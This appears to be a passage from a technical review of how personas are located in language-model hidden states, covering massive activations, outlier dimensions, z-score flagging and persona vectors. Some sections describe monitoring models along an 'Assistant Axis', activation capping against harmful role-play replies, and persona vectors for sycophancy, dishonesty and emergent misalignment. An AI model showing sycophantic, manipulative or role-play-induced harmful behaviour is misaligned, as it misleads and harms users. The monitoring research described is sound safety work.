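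But the comparison was flawed because it used the same data to choose the heads and to calculate the edit. A head that poorly separates true from false answers gets a poor edit, so a randomly chosen head would look unimportant even if a better edit to it could have made the model truthful.

To remove this bias, Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The 16 selected heads then performed about as well as adjusting the attention output of the entire model, but the random heads that had seemed useless before often did just as well. They then tried single heads. Of 24 chosen at random, five matched the full adjustment on their own, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy. If that proportion holds for the rest of the model, around 200 heads could each match it.

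DPN-LE and the value neurons have the same bias because the statistic used to select a neuron also sets the size of its edit. A random neuron would receive almost no change, so adding a random control to DPN-LE in its present form would prove little. A fairer test would be to train the best possible edit for 1,424 random neurons, limit it to the same overall size, and compare the trait scores and fluency.

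The simpler edits can, however, give better evidence of how the model works by itself. Training can force a behaviour through a component that the model doesn't normally use for it, so success at random heads is weak evidence of this. DPN-LE only reproduces a difference that already occurs when the model reads a personality description, and its success shows that this difference is enough to change the answers. But smaller differences of the same kind occur in thousands of other neurons, and Zheng and colleagues did not test their combined effect.

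Ablation avoids this problem because it requires no edit tailored to the component. The persona faded when Izawa and colleagues removed the three attention heads they had identified, but not when they removed random heads. The model evidently needed those three heads to follow the persona prompt, but it may not store the persona in them. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and in these experiments the persona came from a system prompt at the start of the text. If the three heads carry the persona from the prompt to the reply, removing them would stop the model acting in character even if the persona were represented in the hidden states of the prompt. One could check this by removing the same heads from a model that had acquired its persona through training and was given no persona prompt.

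## Dimensions that are extreme for reasons other than persona

Some hidden-state dimensions are extreme in almost every text, reaching values in the thousands while most others stay below 1. Editing one of these dimensions can make the model break down, so researchers can easily mistake it for the location of whatever they are looking for. Other dimensions are large because of the next word's frequency or a full stop at the end of a sentence.

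### Huge values at the first token

Sun, Chen and colleagues introduced the term "massive activation" in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) for a value that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size in its hidden state. In Llama 2 7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. A short sentence produces around 40,000 values per layer, of which at most four are massive. The massive ones occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B, they occur in two other dimensions and only at the first token. In Mixtral 8x7B, they also occur at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

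*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to one layer instead of a gradual build-up. In Llama 2 7B they emerge after layer 2 and barely change until layer 30. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that a late block then cancels them by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. In Llama 3 8B the cancellation happens only in the last feed-forward block, so a search of that model's middle layers will encounter them.

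Massive activations depend much more on position than on meaning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary at the first position, and 99.8 per cent of them produced massive activations there. The exact position can depend on whether the software adds a special start token. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral 7B's massive activations occur at the first full stop if the text has no start token, but move to the start token if there is one.

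A feed-forward block can produce such large values because it multiplies two weighted sums of its input, so its output can grow with the square of the input. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger to a single input dimension in each of six models. In Llama 3.2 1B it is dimension 894. At the first token of one random sequence, it had the value 8.8 after normalisation, while every other dimension was below 2 in size. If $x$ is the value of this dimension, the block's output for large $x$ is approximately

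$$y \approx x^2\,y^*,$$

where $y^*$ is a fixed vector that depends only on the block's weights. A few entries of $y^*$ are far larger than the rest, and these become the massive activations. Doubling $x$ makes them four times as large.

Mao and colleagues also fed the block random numbers. It produced massive activations when they put the largest number in dimension 894, but not when they put it in dimension 0 or 1742. Sun, Canziani and colleagues had described the trigger as a direction rather than a single dimension, and had assumed that the block's non-linear function leaves its input almost unchanged at these tokens. Mao and colleagues found that this was roughly true in only one of their six models. Neither explanation of the massive activations refers to what the text is about.

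### What the extreme values do

Llama 2 7B depends on its massive activations, but how they vary from text to text doesn't seem to matter. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of these activations to zero, average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69 to 37 per cent, and the model could no longer predict ordinary text. When they set the same four to their average values, accuracy didn't change. They conclude that the activations act as biases, constants that the model adds whatever the input.

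The constants affect attention. In later layers, most attention goes to the tokens that have massive activations, a pattern called an attention sink. An and colleagues explain that this could be useful because each head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even if no earlier token is relevant. Sink tokens contribute very little to the output, so attending to them has almost no effect. On this account, the extreme values let each head scale its contribution up or down to suit the context.

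Models can do without massive activations if they are trained differently. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model whose largest activation was 3,818. A second version, trained with the normalisation steps arranged differently, had a largest activation of 92 and predicted text equally well. Attention sinks were almost as common in it. Massive activations therefore seem to be a by-product of one common design, although a model that has learned to use them breaks if they are removed.

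Outlier dimensions are large at most tokens, unlike massive activations, which occur at only a few. Using one common definition, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which had massive activations.

Macocco and colleagues studied outlier dimensions in the last layer, where they found no massive activations, and concluded that most models use these dimensions to predict common words. When they set the 12 outlier dimensions of Llama 3 8B to zero, the model's accuracy at predicting the next word fell from 49.2 to 41.8 per cent, and the number of different words it predicted rose from 8,034 to 12,030. When they instead set the other 4,084 dimensions to zero, it predicted only 150 different words or punctuation marks. Across 50,000 passages, it most often predicted "in" (about 15,000 times) and a comma (about 10,000).

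These dimensions raise the scores of common words even when a common word would be wrong. In Pythia 12B, for example, they raise the score of "the" in passages where the model goes on to predict "States", so the remaining dimensions have to raise the score of "States" by more. But in three of the eight models, including Gemma 2 9B, the outlier dimensions did not have this function.

An outlier dimension can also contain task-specific information. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight small models on tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. They then predicted the answer from the dimension with the largest variance alone, based on whether its value was above or below a cut-off. Average accuracy fell only from 81.9 to 79.7 per cent in GPT-2, but from 83.6 to 69.4 per cent in BERT. A different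 outlier dimension sometimes did much better in BERT.

Fine-tuning trains a model to make one distinction as clear as possible, and a high-variance dimension is a convenient place to encode it. An ordinary chat model has had no such training for a trait like extraversion. The result shows that a single dimension can encode a whole yes-or-no judgement, though this varies between models, so it is unwise to discard outlier dimensions automatically.

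### School subjects in Gemma and Qwen

Roh and colleagues argue that extreme dimensions are specialised units for particular fields of knowledge. They set one dimension at a time to zero in every layer and identified the dimension whose removal lowered accuracy most on each of the 57 MMLU subjects. Removing that dimension lowered accuracy by an average of 14.6 points in Gemma 2 2B (from 56.5 to 42.0 per cent) and 51.3 points in Qwen 3 8B (from 73.3 to 22.0 per cent). Removing the dimension ranked tenth for each subject lowered it by an average of only about four points in either model.

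Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so Qwen without its worst dimension has stopped working altogether instead of losing its knowledge of one subject, as one would expect from removing a massive activation. Roh and colleagues only tried setting the dimension to zero. The experiment in Llama 2 suggests a better test: replacing the dimension with its average value. If accuracy in biology still fell, the variation in that dimension would matter for biology.

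Testing every dimension in this way is slow, so they propose a shortcut based on size. For each question $q$ and layer $l$, they average dimension $j$ over all the tokens, which gives a number $a_{q,l}$. The dimension's score is the average size of these numbers, ignoring their signs, over all $Q$ questions and $L$ layers:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{QL}\sum_{q,\,l}|a_{q,l}|.$$ The 100 dimensions with the highest scores are the "domain-critical" dimensions for that subject.

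In Gemma, this list of 100 contains on average 89 per cent of the ten dimensions whose removal does the most damage. A random 100 out of 2,304 would contain about 4 per cent of them, so size is a good guide to which dimensions matter most to the model. But those ten make up at most a tenth of the list. In high-school biology, the first dimension has a score of 115, the 100th has 1.88, and the average over all dimensions is 1.17, so the lower part of the list isn't extreme.

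The score also doesn't compare subjects. It measures how large a dimension is when the model reads biology questions, so a dimension can score high for biology even if it is just as large for history. Eight of the ten highest-scoring dimensions for high-school biology are also in the top ten for high-school mathematics. One of the eight responds to words such as "the" and "is", and another to the exam's instructions.

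Roh and colleagues describe three dimensions of Gemma in detail. To see what each responds to, they took the 100 tokens with the highest values and had a language model label them:

| Dimension | Rank in biology | Rank in mathematics | Labels of its top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 334 | 1 | 1 | Biology terms 84% in biology, mathematics terms 53% in mathematics |
| 1046 | Below 10 | 8 | Numbers 34% and variables 19% in mathematics, general words 44% in biology |
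| 2106 | 7 | Below 10 | Biology terms 73% in biology, general words 54% in mathematics |

Dimension 334 also ranks first in computer science and chemistry, so it can't be specific to any of these subjects. Its value is largest at the start token, about 2,044, and falls to 326 at the next token. Later in one biology question, it is 147 at "biology" and 148 at "lipids", compared with 118 at "questions" and 116 at "about". The dimension is therefore large everywhere and roughly a quarter larger at topic words. Its values at "biology" (147.3) and "mathematics" (146.6) are nearly the same, so it can't be used to distinguish the two subjects, although Roh and colleagues describe it as a marker of the subject. In Llama 3.1 8B, dimension 4055 behaves similarly and ranks fifth in both subjects.

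Dimensions 1046 and 2106 are better candidates for subject dimensions. Dimension 2106 is highest at tokens such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation" in a question about respiration, and at "acids" and "glycerol" in a question about lipids. The percentages in the table probably overstate the evidence for this, though, because the language model was prompted to prefer subject categories over general ones when labelling. There is also no figure for the share of biology terms among all the tokens in the questions.

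A control experiment suggests that the flagged dimensions are partly specific to their subject. Removing a subject's fifth-ranked dimension lowered performance by 3.4 points on average, while removing the fifth-ranked dimension of a different, randomly chosen subject lowered it by 1.9 points, more than half as much. Removing the subject's own dimension did more damage at all five ranks that Roh and colleagues tested.

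### The three-standard-deviation rule

The part of the study most similar to persona flagging compares how often each dimension passes the three-standard-deviation cut-off in biology and in mathematics. Dimensions 682 and 1261 pass it more often in biology, and dimensions 987 and 1046 pass it more often in mathematics, each by more than 30 percentage points.

Roh and colleagues don't specify which mean they use. If they had calculated the mean and standard deviation from equal numbers of biology and mathematics questions pooled together, at most a ninth of all the values could pass the cut-off. A dimension could then pass it in at most two-ninths (22 per cent) of the questions in one subject, so a gap of 30 points would be impossible. They most likely compared each value with the other dimensions of the same hidden state, which favours dimensions that are always large.

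With that version of the rule, a dimension shows a gap between subjects only if its values are near the cut-off. A dimension that is normally 2.9 standard deviations from the mean in mathematics and 3.1 in biology will exceed the cut-off much more often in biology. The rule would miss a dimension that separates the subjects perfectly but never exceeds two standard deviations. The gaps it finds do represent real differences, since a gap of 30 percentage points requires an effect size of at least 0.77 if the values are normally distributed with equal spread in both subjects. This comparison is therefore better evidence of specificity than the size score, though it probably finds only a fraction of the dimensions that differ.

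### A steering result that depends on tuning

Roh and colleagues then tested whether their domain-critical dimensions are useful for steering. For each subject, they subtracted the average hidden state for questions that Gemma answered wrongly from the average for those it answered correctly. They added this vector to the model's hidden states, either in full or only in the domain-critical dimensions. The restricted version gave higher accuracy in 34 of the 57 subjects and the full version in 5, and they tied in 18. The average gain was 3.09 points for the restricted version and 1.51 points for the full version.

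A sign test treats each subject as a coin toss and gives the probability of such a split if neither method were better. The test usually leaves out ties, which makes this result look very strong, because a split at least as uneven as 34 to 5, in either direction, would occur about twice in a million tries. If ties count against the restricted version, so that it must win in a majority of all 57 subjects, the probability is 0.18.

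The comparison favored the restricted vector. For each subject, Roh and colleagues tried ten steering strengths with the full vector, but 50 combinations of strength and number of dimensions with the restricted one. They then reported each method's best result on the same 50 questions they had used to select it. Trying more settings tends to raise the best score even if none of them helps. With independent, normally distributed noise, the best of 50 tries is on average 0.7 standard deviations higher than the best of 10.

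They also report results with the number of dimensions fixed, so that both methods have ten attempts:

| Dimensions steered | Restricted wins | Full wins | Ties | Average gain, restricted | Sign test without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 16 | 21 | 1.47 | p ≈ 0.62 |
| 200 | 23 | 17 | 17 | 1.61 | p ≈ 0.43 |
| 300 | 19 | 12 | 26 | 1.86 | p ≈ 0.28 |
| 400 | 18 | 14 | 25 | 1.86 | p ≈ 0.60 |
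| 500 | 21 | 11 | 25 | 2.07 | p ≈ 0.11 |

The restricted version does better in every row, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The five rows aren't independent confirmations, because they use the same questions and overlapping sets of dimensions. Roh and colleagues found similar advantages in four other models, but reported the best settings there as well. The margin of 34 to 5 is therefore weak evidence that the chosen dimensions are better places to steer.

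### Artefacts or functional units

Researchers have mostly treated extreme dimensions as artefacts of training that distort comparisons between hidden states and make models harder to compress. Rudman and colleagues, and later Roh and colleagues, regard these dimensions as functional units. The evidence supports parts of both views, because a dimension can have a large constant part and a smaller part that varies with the text. For example, the value of dimension 334 is usually close to 120 at ordinary tokens, and topic words raise it by 20 or 30.

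Setting such a dimension to zero removes both its constant part and its varying part. The resulting damage may come entirely from losing the constant, which the model uses but which is unrelated to any subject or persona. Only the varying part could represent a persona, so testing it requires an experiment that leaves the constant in place. None of these studies includes such an experiment on personas.

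### When standardising removes an outlier, and when it doesn't

The z-score rule compares each dimension with its own baseline, which takes care of the simplest case. Suppose a value is the sum of a constant $c$ and a part $v$ that varies with the text. The constant is in both the persona value and the baseline mean, so it cancels:

$$z = \frac{(c+v)-(c+\bar{v}_B)}{\sigma} = \frac{v-\bar{v}_B}{\sigma}.$$

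Here $\bar{v}_B$ is the baseline mean of the varying part. In Llama 2 13B, one massive activation averages −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6. If the activation equals that average in a persona text, its z-score is 0.

The same activation can also produce a misleading flag because its standard deviation is only about 1 per cent of its size, so a change of 3.4 per cent moves it by three standard deviations. The model probably makes little use of such changes. When Sun, Chen and colleagues removed this variation by replacing Llama 2 13B's massive activations with their averages, accuracy went from 71.94 to 71.92 per cent. They did not test personas, but a flag on a dimension like this still needs separate evidence that the variation matters.

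Rounding can make the problem much worse. Many models, including Llama 3 8B in the experiments of Macocco and colleagues, run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 16 between 2,048 and 4,096. Suppose a dimension is 2,048 in 299 baseline texts and 2,064 in one. Its standard deviation is 0.92, so a persona text with 2,064 gets a z-score of 17, even though 2,064 is only one rounding step above 2,048.

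The start token causes trouble when researchers average over tokens. Take a dimension like 334, with 2,044 at the start token, and suppose for simplicity that it has 115 at all the others. Its average over a text of $T$ tokens is

$$115 + \frac{1929}{T}.$$

If the baseline texts are 14, 15 and 16 tokens long in equal numbers, the averages have a mean of 244 and a standard deviation of 7. A 12-token persona text has an average of 276 and a z-score of 4.5, even though every token after the first has the same value as in the baseline. Leaving out the start token removes the effect. Lu and colleagues avoided it by averaging only over the model's replies.

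Using only the last token also avoids the start token, but the last token may itself have a massive activation, as the first full stop in a text does in Llama 2 7B. If the persona statements end in a full stop and the baseline statements don't, the two groups will differ by thousands in a couple of dimensions. Granite's unexplained distances of up to 28,000 between matching and non-matching statements could have a similar cause. Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed that the hidden states of tokens with massive activations are nearly identical after normalisation, so these tokens are a poor place to look for a persona.

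Word frequency is harder to deal with because it produces a real difference between the groups. Macocco and colleagues found that the values of many last-layer outlier dimensions rise or fall with the frequency of the word the model is about to predict. If conservative statements tend to stop where a common word would follow, and baseline statements where a rare one would, those dimensions will differ between the groups, and standardising them won't help. Macocco and colleagues also cite earlier work in which extreme dimensions in hidden layers were larger for more frequent input words. A persona that uses plain language could differ from a scholarly baseline for this reason alone, so baseline matching needs to cover word frequency too.

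### Robust scaling, clipping and other checks

A few baseline texts with huge values can hide a real difference. Suppose a dimension is normally close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, but equals 50 in 3 of 300 baseline texts. Those three texts raise the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to about 5. A persona that moves the dimension to 1, five times its normal standard deviation, then gets a z-score of only 0.1.

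With robust scaling, such as Iglewicz and Hoaglin's median-based score, the three texts have almost no influence and the result is about 5. However, the score is undefined in the rounding example, because more than half of the baseline values are identical and the median absolute deviation is therefore 0.

Setting a minimum for the divisor, for example 1 per cent of the dimension's typical size, fixes this. In the rounding example, the minimum is about 20, which lowers the z-score from 17 to 0.8. The choice of percentage is a judgement, so it helps to check whether 0.5 or 2 per cent would flag different dimensions. Running the model in 32-bit numbers also reduces the rounding.

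Clipping replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit. It is most useful for statistics that combine all the dimensions, such as distances and main axes of variation, because a single huge dimension can dominate them. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used it in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* to check measures of how widely a model's hidden states spread across dimensions, including the participation ratio. In the eight models they studied, the largest dimension accounted for 9 per cent of the variance on average, and the top five for 19 per cent. When they clipped those five at three standard deviations from the mean and recalculated the measures, the ranking of the models did not change.

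That check was fairly mild, because outliers inflate the standard deviation and so raise the limit meant to contain them. In the example with three values of 50, a limit of three ordinary standard deviations would reduce them only to about 15, while one based on the median absolute deviation would reduce them to 0.6. Chakraborty and colleagues also used the last layer by default, whereas massive activations are mainly found in the middle layers. They found that nearly all the variance in the middle layers of all eight models lay along a single direction. Including start tokens with the rest would produce that pattern, so a search for a persona along the main axes of a middle layer should exclude those tokens first.

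It also helps to find out which dimensions are extreme before any persona is involved. A researcher can run neutral texts through the model, list the dimensions that are always among the largest, and check how many of the flagged dimensions are on the list. The variation in a listed dimension may still be informative, so the dimension should be tested further rather than dropped. One test is to correlate it with the frequency of the predicted next word, using only the baseline texts. If the correlation is strong, frequency may explain the flag. Another test is to fix the dimension at its baseline average while the model plays the persona. This removes the dimension's variation but keeps its usual large value, so if the persona weakens, the model was probably using the variation.

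## Persona vectors: traits as directions spread over many dimensions

Most researchers who look for personas in hidden states use persona vectors instead of single dimensions. A persona vector is the difference, across all dimensions, between the average hidden states with and without a trait. It can separate two groups of texts almost perfectly even when no single dimension comes near a z-score of 3.

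### From contrasting replies to a vector

Anthropic's pipeline takes the name and description of a trait and automatically writes prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, spell out the steps in their own version. The model responds to 20 questions, such as what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, under five wordings of a prompt that elicits the trait, which gives 100 replies. It does the same under prompts for the opposite. A second language model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard replies that fall short. For each remaining reply, they average the hidden state at one layer over all the generated tokens. The persona vector is the difference between the two group means:

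$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

The z-score procedure computes almost the same thing as a persona vector $v$. Dividing coordinate $j$ of $v$ by the standard deviation of dimension $j$ in the replies without the trait gives $z_j$. Flagging therefore standardises a persona vector and deletes every coordinate below the cut-off. The main difference is that the persona vector method keeps the small coordinates.

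To monitor a trait, a researcher projects new hidden states onto the trait's vector $v$. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) averages the layer-20 hidden states over a reply to get $a$, then takes the dot product $\langle a, v\rangle$, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. Anthropic's researchers tried system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and found that the projection just before the reply began predicted the trait in the reply.

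*Neural Transparency* (2025) reports figures for a similar test, which used five system prompts at each of five levels of a trait. The trait level explained 73 to 90 per cent of the variance in the projection for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity. It explained 56 to 57 per cent for sycophancy and encouragement, and only 34 per cent for hallucination, presumably because whether a model invents facts depends on the question as well as on its persona.

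In *PERSONA* (2026), steering with a "nervous" vector raised the nervousness score from 13.0 to 96.8 out of 100. It also raised carelessness from 2.8 to 18.2, because the vectors for the two traits overlap.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. In Qwen3 8B, steering raised scores for general traits such as sarcasm and optimism by 21 points on average, but raised scores for assistant traits such as resourcefulness by less than 4. They classed 28 traits as steerable and 24 as traits the model already shows strongly. A trait that starts at 90 out of 100 has little room to rise, so a small gain doesn't mean the vector is wrong.

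A vector that steers a model successfully isn't necessarily the one direction that the model uses. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for identical directions to 0 for perpendicular ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from a model that had completed only about 0.22 per cent of its pretraining. These vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, an angle of more than 70 degrees, yet they could still steer the finished chat model. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered sycophancy with vectors for roles such as "skeptic". The role vectors rivalled a vector made specifically for sycophancy, although their cosine similarity with it was below 0.17. Zeng and colleagues cite a proof that experiments of this kind can't identify a steering vector uniquely. Persona vectors have much the same weakness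 as the edited attention heads that Wang and Veitch examined, because several different edits can produce the same behaviour.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied how the vectors for 275 character roles relate to one another. They had between 377 and 463 vectors per model because they averaged replies that fully adopted a role separately from replies that only partly did. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. According to Beckmann and Butlin's summary, the number of components needed to cover 70 per cent of the variance between roles was 4 in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B.

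The first component has roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and bard, ghost and leviathan at the other. The three models order the roles along it in nearly the same way, with correlations above 0.92. Each model's default character is within 3 per cent of the range from the consultant end. On the other nine components that Lu and colleagues checked, the default is well inside the range.

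They therefore defined an Assistant Axis as the average hidden state of the default Assistant minus the average of all the fully adopted roles. This axis has a cosine above 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) rebuilt the axis using only five roles from the far end and reached a cosine of 0.83 with the published version. Axes for other languages matched the English axis less closely, with a cosine of 0.73 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.60 for those with little.

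The axis is useful for monitoring. Models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. A model's position on the axis in one turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the next, at 0.39 to 0.52. That leaves most of the variation unexplained, partly because the axis measures distance from the Assistant, not harmfulness. For example, the "angel" and "demon" personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

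Lu and colleagues also used it for control, with a method they call activation capping. If $v$ is the axis scaled to length one and $\tau$ is a minimum position on it, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0).$$

If $\tau$ is 20, a hidden state at 14 moves up to 20, and one at 25 stays where it is. Setting $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of normal positions and applying the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful replies to prompts that exploit role-play by nearly 60 per cent, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The method doesn't require knowing which dimensions contribute most to the axis.

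### Ten standard deviations and no flags

The main argument against flagging takes the earlier example of a trait spread over a hundred dimensions much further. Suppose a trait shifts the hidden state by 10 standard deviations along a direction with equal weights on all 4,096 dimensions, and that the noise in each dimension is independent and equally large. Each weight is then $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64. Each dimension therefore moves by

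$$\frac{10}{64} \approx 0.16$$

standard deviations. A cut-off halfway between the groups misclassifies about one text in 3.5 million if it uses the whole direction. If it uses a single dimension, it is right 53 per cent of the time.

If the same shift of 10 is spread equally over only five dimensions, each moves by $10/\sqrt{5}$, or 4.47 standard deviations, and the z-score rule flags all five.

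| | Spread over 4,096 dimensions | Concentrated in five |
|---|---|---|
| Shift along the direction | 10 | 10 |
| Shift of each affected dimension | 0.16 | 4.47 |
| Dimensions flagged at a cut-off of 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Texts sorted correctly by one affected dimension | 53% | 99% |
| Texts sorted correctly by the whole direction | Over 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

A shift of $S$ spread evenly over $k$ dimensions moves each by $S/\sqrt{k}$, so a cut-off of $c$ detects it only if $k$ is less than $(S/c)^2$. A shift of 10 can therefore be spread over at most 11 dimensions and still be detected with a cut-off of 3, or at most 156 with the cut-off of 0.8 that Zheng and colleagues used for neurons.

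The rule also fails with other versions of the z-score. If a researcher standardises single texts, a text with the trait has on average about 12 dimensions with z-scores beyond ±3, compared with 11 for a neutral text. The standard-error version does detect the trait, but it flags about 570 dimensions with 300 texts per group and about 2,800 with 1,000, although the trait involves all 4,096 dimensions equally in both cases.

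Real dimensions are correlated, and even small correlations have a large effect when thousands of terms are added. If every pair of dimensions had a correlation of just 0.01, lined up with the trait, the noise along the direction would be 6.5 times larger. Each dimension would then have to move by about 1.0 to keep the groups 10 standard deviations apart, which is much more than without the correlations but still well below a cut-off of 3.

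Testing a direction on the same texts used to estimate it can make two groups look different when they aren't, and this problem is worse than the one for flags. With 300 texts per group and no real difference, chance still makes the two means differ slightly in every dimension. If the noise is independent across dimensions, these differences add up to a vector 5.2 standard deviations long. Projecting the same 600 texts onto that vector makes the groups appear 5.2 standard deviations apart, but the separation vanishes on new texts. For the real trait in the example, an estimated vector would still separate new texts by about 8.9 standard deviations, so the method works well as long as the test uses new texts.

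Z-scores also work on directions. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two kinds of training text that implant the same false fact in a model. It projects hidden states onto eight persona vectors and standardises the projections. The two kinds of text differed in sycophancy for all seven facts tested, but in dishonesty for only four and in manipulativeness for three. Choosing eight directions in advance reduces the problem of multiple testing, because the Bonferroni cut-off is a z-score of about 2.7 for eight tests, compared with 4.4 for 4,096 tests. However, the search can find only traits for which someone has already made a vector.

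### Measuring how concentrated a vector is

Researchers don't have to guess which half of the table applies, because the persona vector's own coordinates contain the answer. The formula is the earlier participation ratio, with squared coordinates in place of variances:

$$PR(v) = \frac{\left(\sum_j v_j^2\right)^2}{\sum_j v_j^4}.$$

The participation ratio is 4,096 for the evenly spread trait, 5 for the concentrated one and 1 for a trait on a single dimension. Other fields have long used it the same way. *Collective Correlations of Brodmann Areas fMRI Study with RMT-Denoising* (2013) reports a ratio of 34.4 out of a possible 41 for the main pattern of activity across brain regions, so nearly all the regions take part. *Influence and Influenceability* (2022) uses the inverse of the ratio to measure how localised patterns in networks are.

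A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a participation ratio of about 1,365, a third of the maximum, because its coordinates follow a bell curve and are not all the same size. If a persona vector's ratio is near 1,365, that suggests the trait has no special relation to the individual dimensions, while a ratio of 20 would be very strong evidence that it does.

The ratio should be calculated after dividing each coordinate by its dimension's standard deviation. Suppose one dimension of the evenly spread trait had a standard deviation 64 times that of the others, as some of the huge dimensions do. In raw units, it would account for half the vector's squared length, and the ratio would drop from 4,096 to 4. Sampling noise also pulls the ratio towards the value for a random direction. With 300 texts per group, the estimate would be about 8 instead of 5 for the five-dimension trait, and about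 2,300 instead of 4,096 for the evenly spread trait. No persona study seems to have published this ratio, although anyone with a persona vector and the baseline standard deviations could easily calculate it.

A low ratio doesn't prove that the flagged dimensions contain the whole trait. Suppose half of the trait's squared length falls on five dimensions and the other half is spread over the remaining 4,091. The ratio is then 20, and the rule flags all five dimensions because each moves by 3.2 standard deviations. If a researcher deleted those five, the rest would still separate the groups by 7.1 standard deviations, enough to sort more than 99.9 per cent of texts correctly.

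### A few components can still use every dimension

Each of the "4 to 19 components" is a direction that can have weight on every hidden-state dimension, so the small number of components is not evidence that personas occupy only a few dimensions. If personas differed along one line with equal weights on all 4,096 dimensions, persona space would have one component, and the participation ratio of that component's coordinates would be 4,096. If 19 traits each moved a different single dimension, there would be 19 components, each with a participation ratio of 1.

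*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) also finds that a few components capture much of the variation among traits. In a hidden state of 3,584 dimensions, two components account for 59 per cent of the variance among 385 trait directions. One is related to intellect and refinement, the other to warmth. Psychologists found similar axes in people's judgements of personality in the 1960s. The 59 per cent figure describes how the traits resemble one another, and it would be the same whether the two components used ten dimensions or all 3,584.

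The shared name adds to the confusion. The earlier participation ratio is based on variances and describes a whole set of hidden states, not one vector's coordinates. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) computes that version for a set of persona vectors. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, the ratio across 1,000 persona prompts was 10.5 per cent lower at the last layer after researchers trained the model on insecure code. The personas had become less varied, but the ratio doesn't show whether any of them became more concentrated in particular dimensions.

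### A rotation changes the flags but not the model

Rotating the coordinates of the hidden state changes which dimensions are flagged but not the number of components. *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which rotating the vector (1, 10) by 45 degrees turns it into about (7.8, 6.4), which has no extreme value. Applied to the five-dimension trait, a random rotation would leave a typical shift of 0.16 per dimension and a largest shift of about 0.6, so no dimensions would be flagged.

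By the earlier rotation argument, the model itself would behave exactly as before. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the algebra for a simplified block that multiplies the hidden state $x$ by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, applies a non-linear function $\sigma$ and multiplies by a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. Let $Q$ be a rotation and $Q^\top$ its reverse. Replace $x$ with $Qx$, $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$. The new output is

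$$QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Qx) = Q\,W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x),$$

which is the old output, rotated. The rotation cancels before the non-linear function sees anything, and every layer can do the same. One exception is LayerNorm, a normalisation step that subtracts the average of the coordinates and so treats one direction differently, but Llama's version omits the subtraction. Engineers rely on this result. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates whole models to remove extreme values, so that their numbers fit into four bits.

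Training gives the hidden state a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes that differ systematically from other directions, so a flagged dimension is not a completely arbitrary direction. Elhage and colleagues found values beyond 6 in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions in a typical layer of their model. They also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher when a few values are extreme. For coordinates that average zero, kurtosis equals the number of dimensions divided by the participation ratio. The kurtosis was far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

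Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, because the direction of its updates depends on the choice of axes. Adam scales each weight's update according to the recent size of that weight's own gradients. Suppose the gradient, the direction in which the error changes fastest, is (3, 4) for two weights. Plain gradient descent moves along that line in any coordinates. Adam's first step is equally large for both weights, so it moves along (1, 1). If we first rotate the coordinates so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves along the gradient.

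Later experiments support the suspicion. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that the privileged basis did not appear when a 12-million-parameter model was trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that rotating the coordinates changed the matrix Adam learned by about a third of its size, while swapping axes or reversing their signs changed nothing. Gradient descent gave the same matrix in every case.

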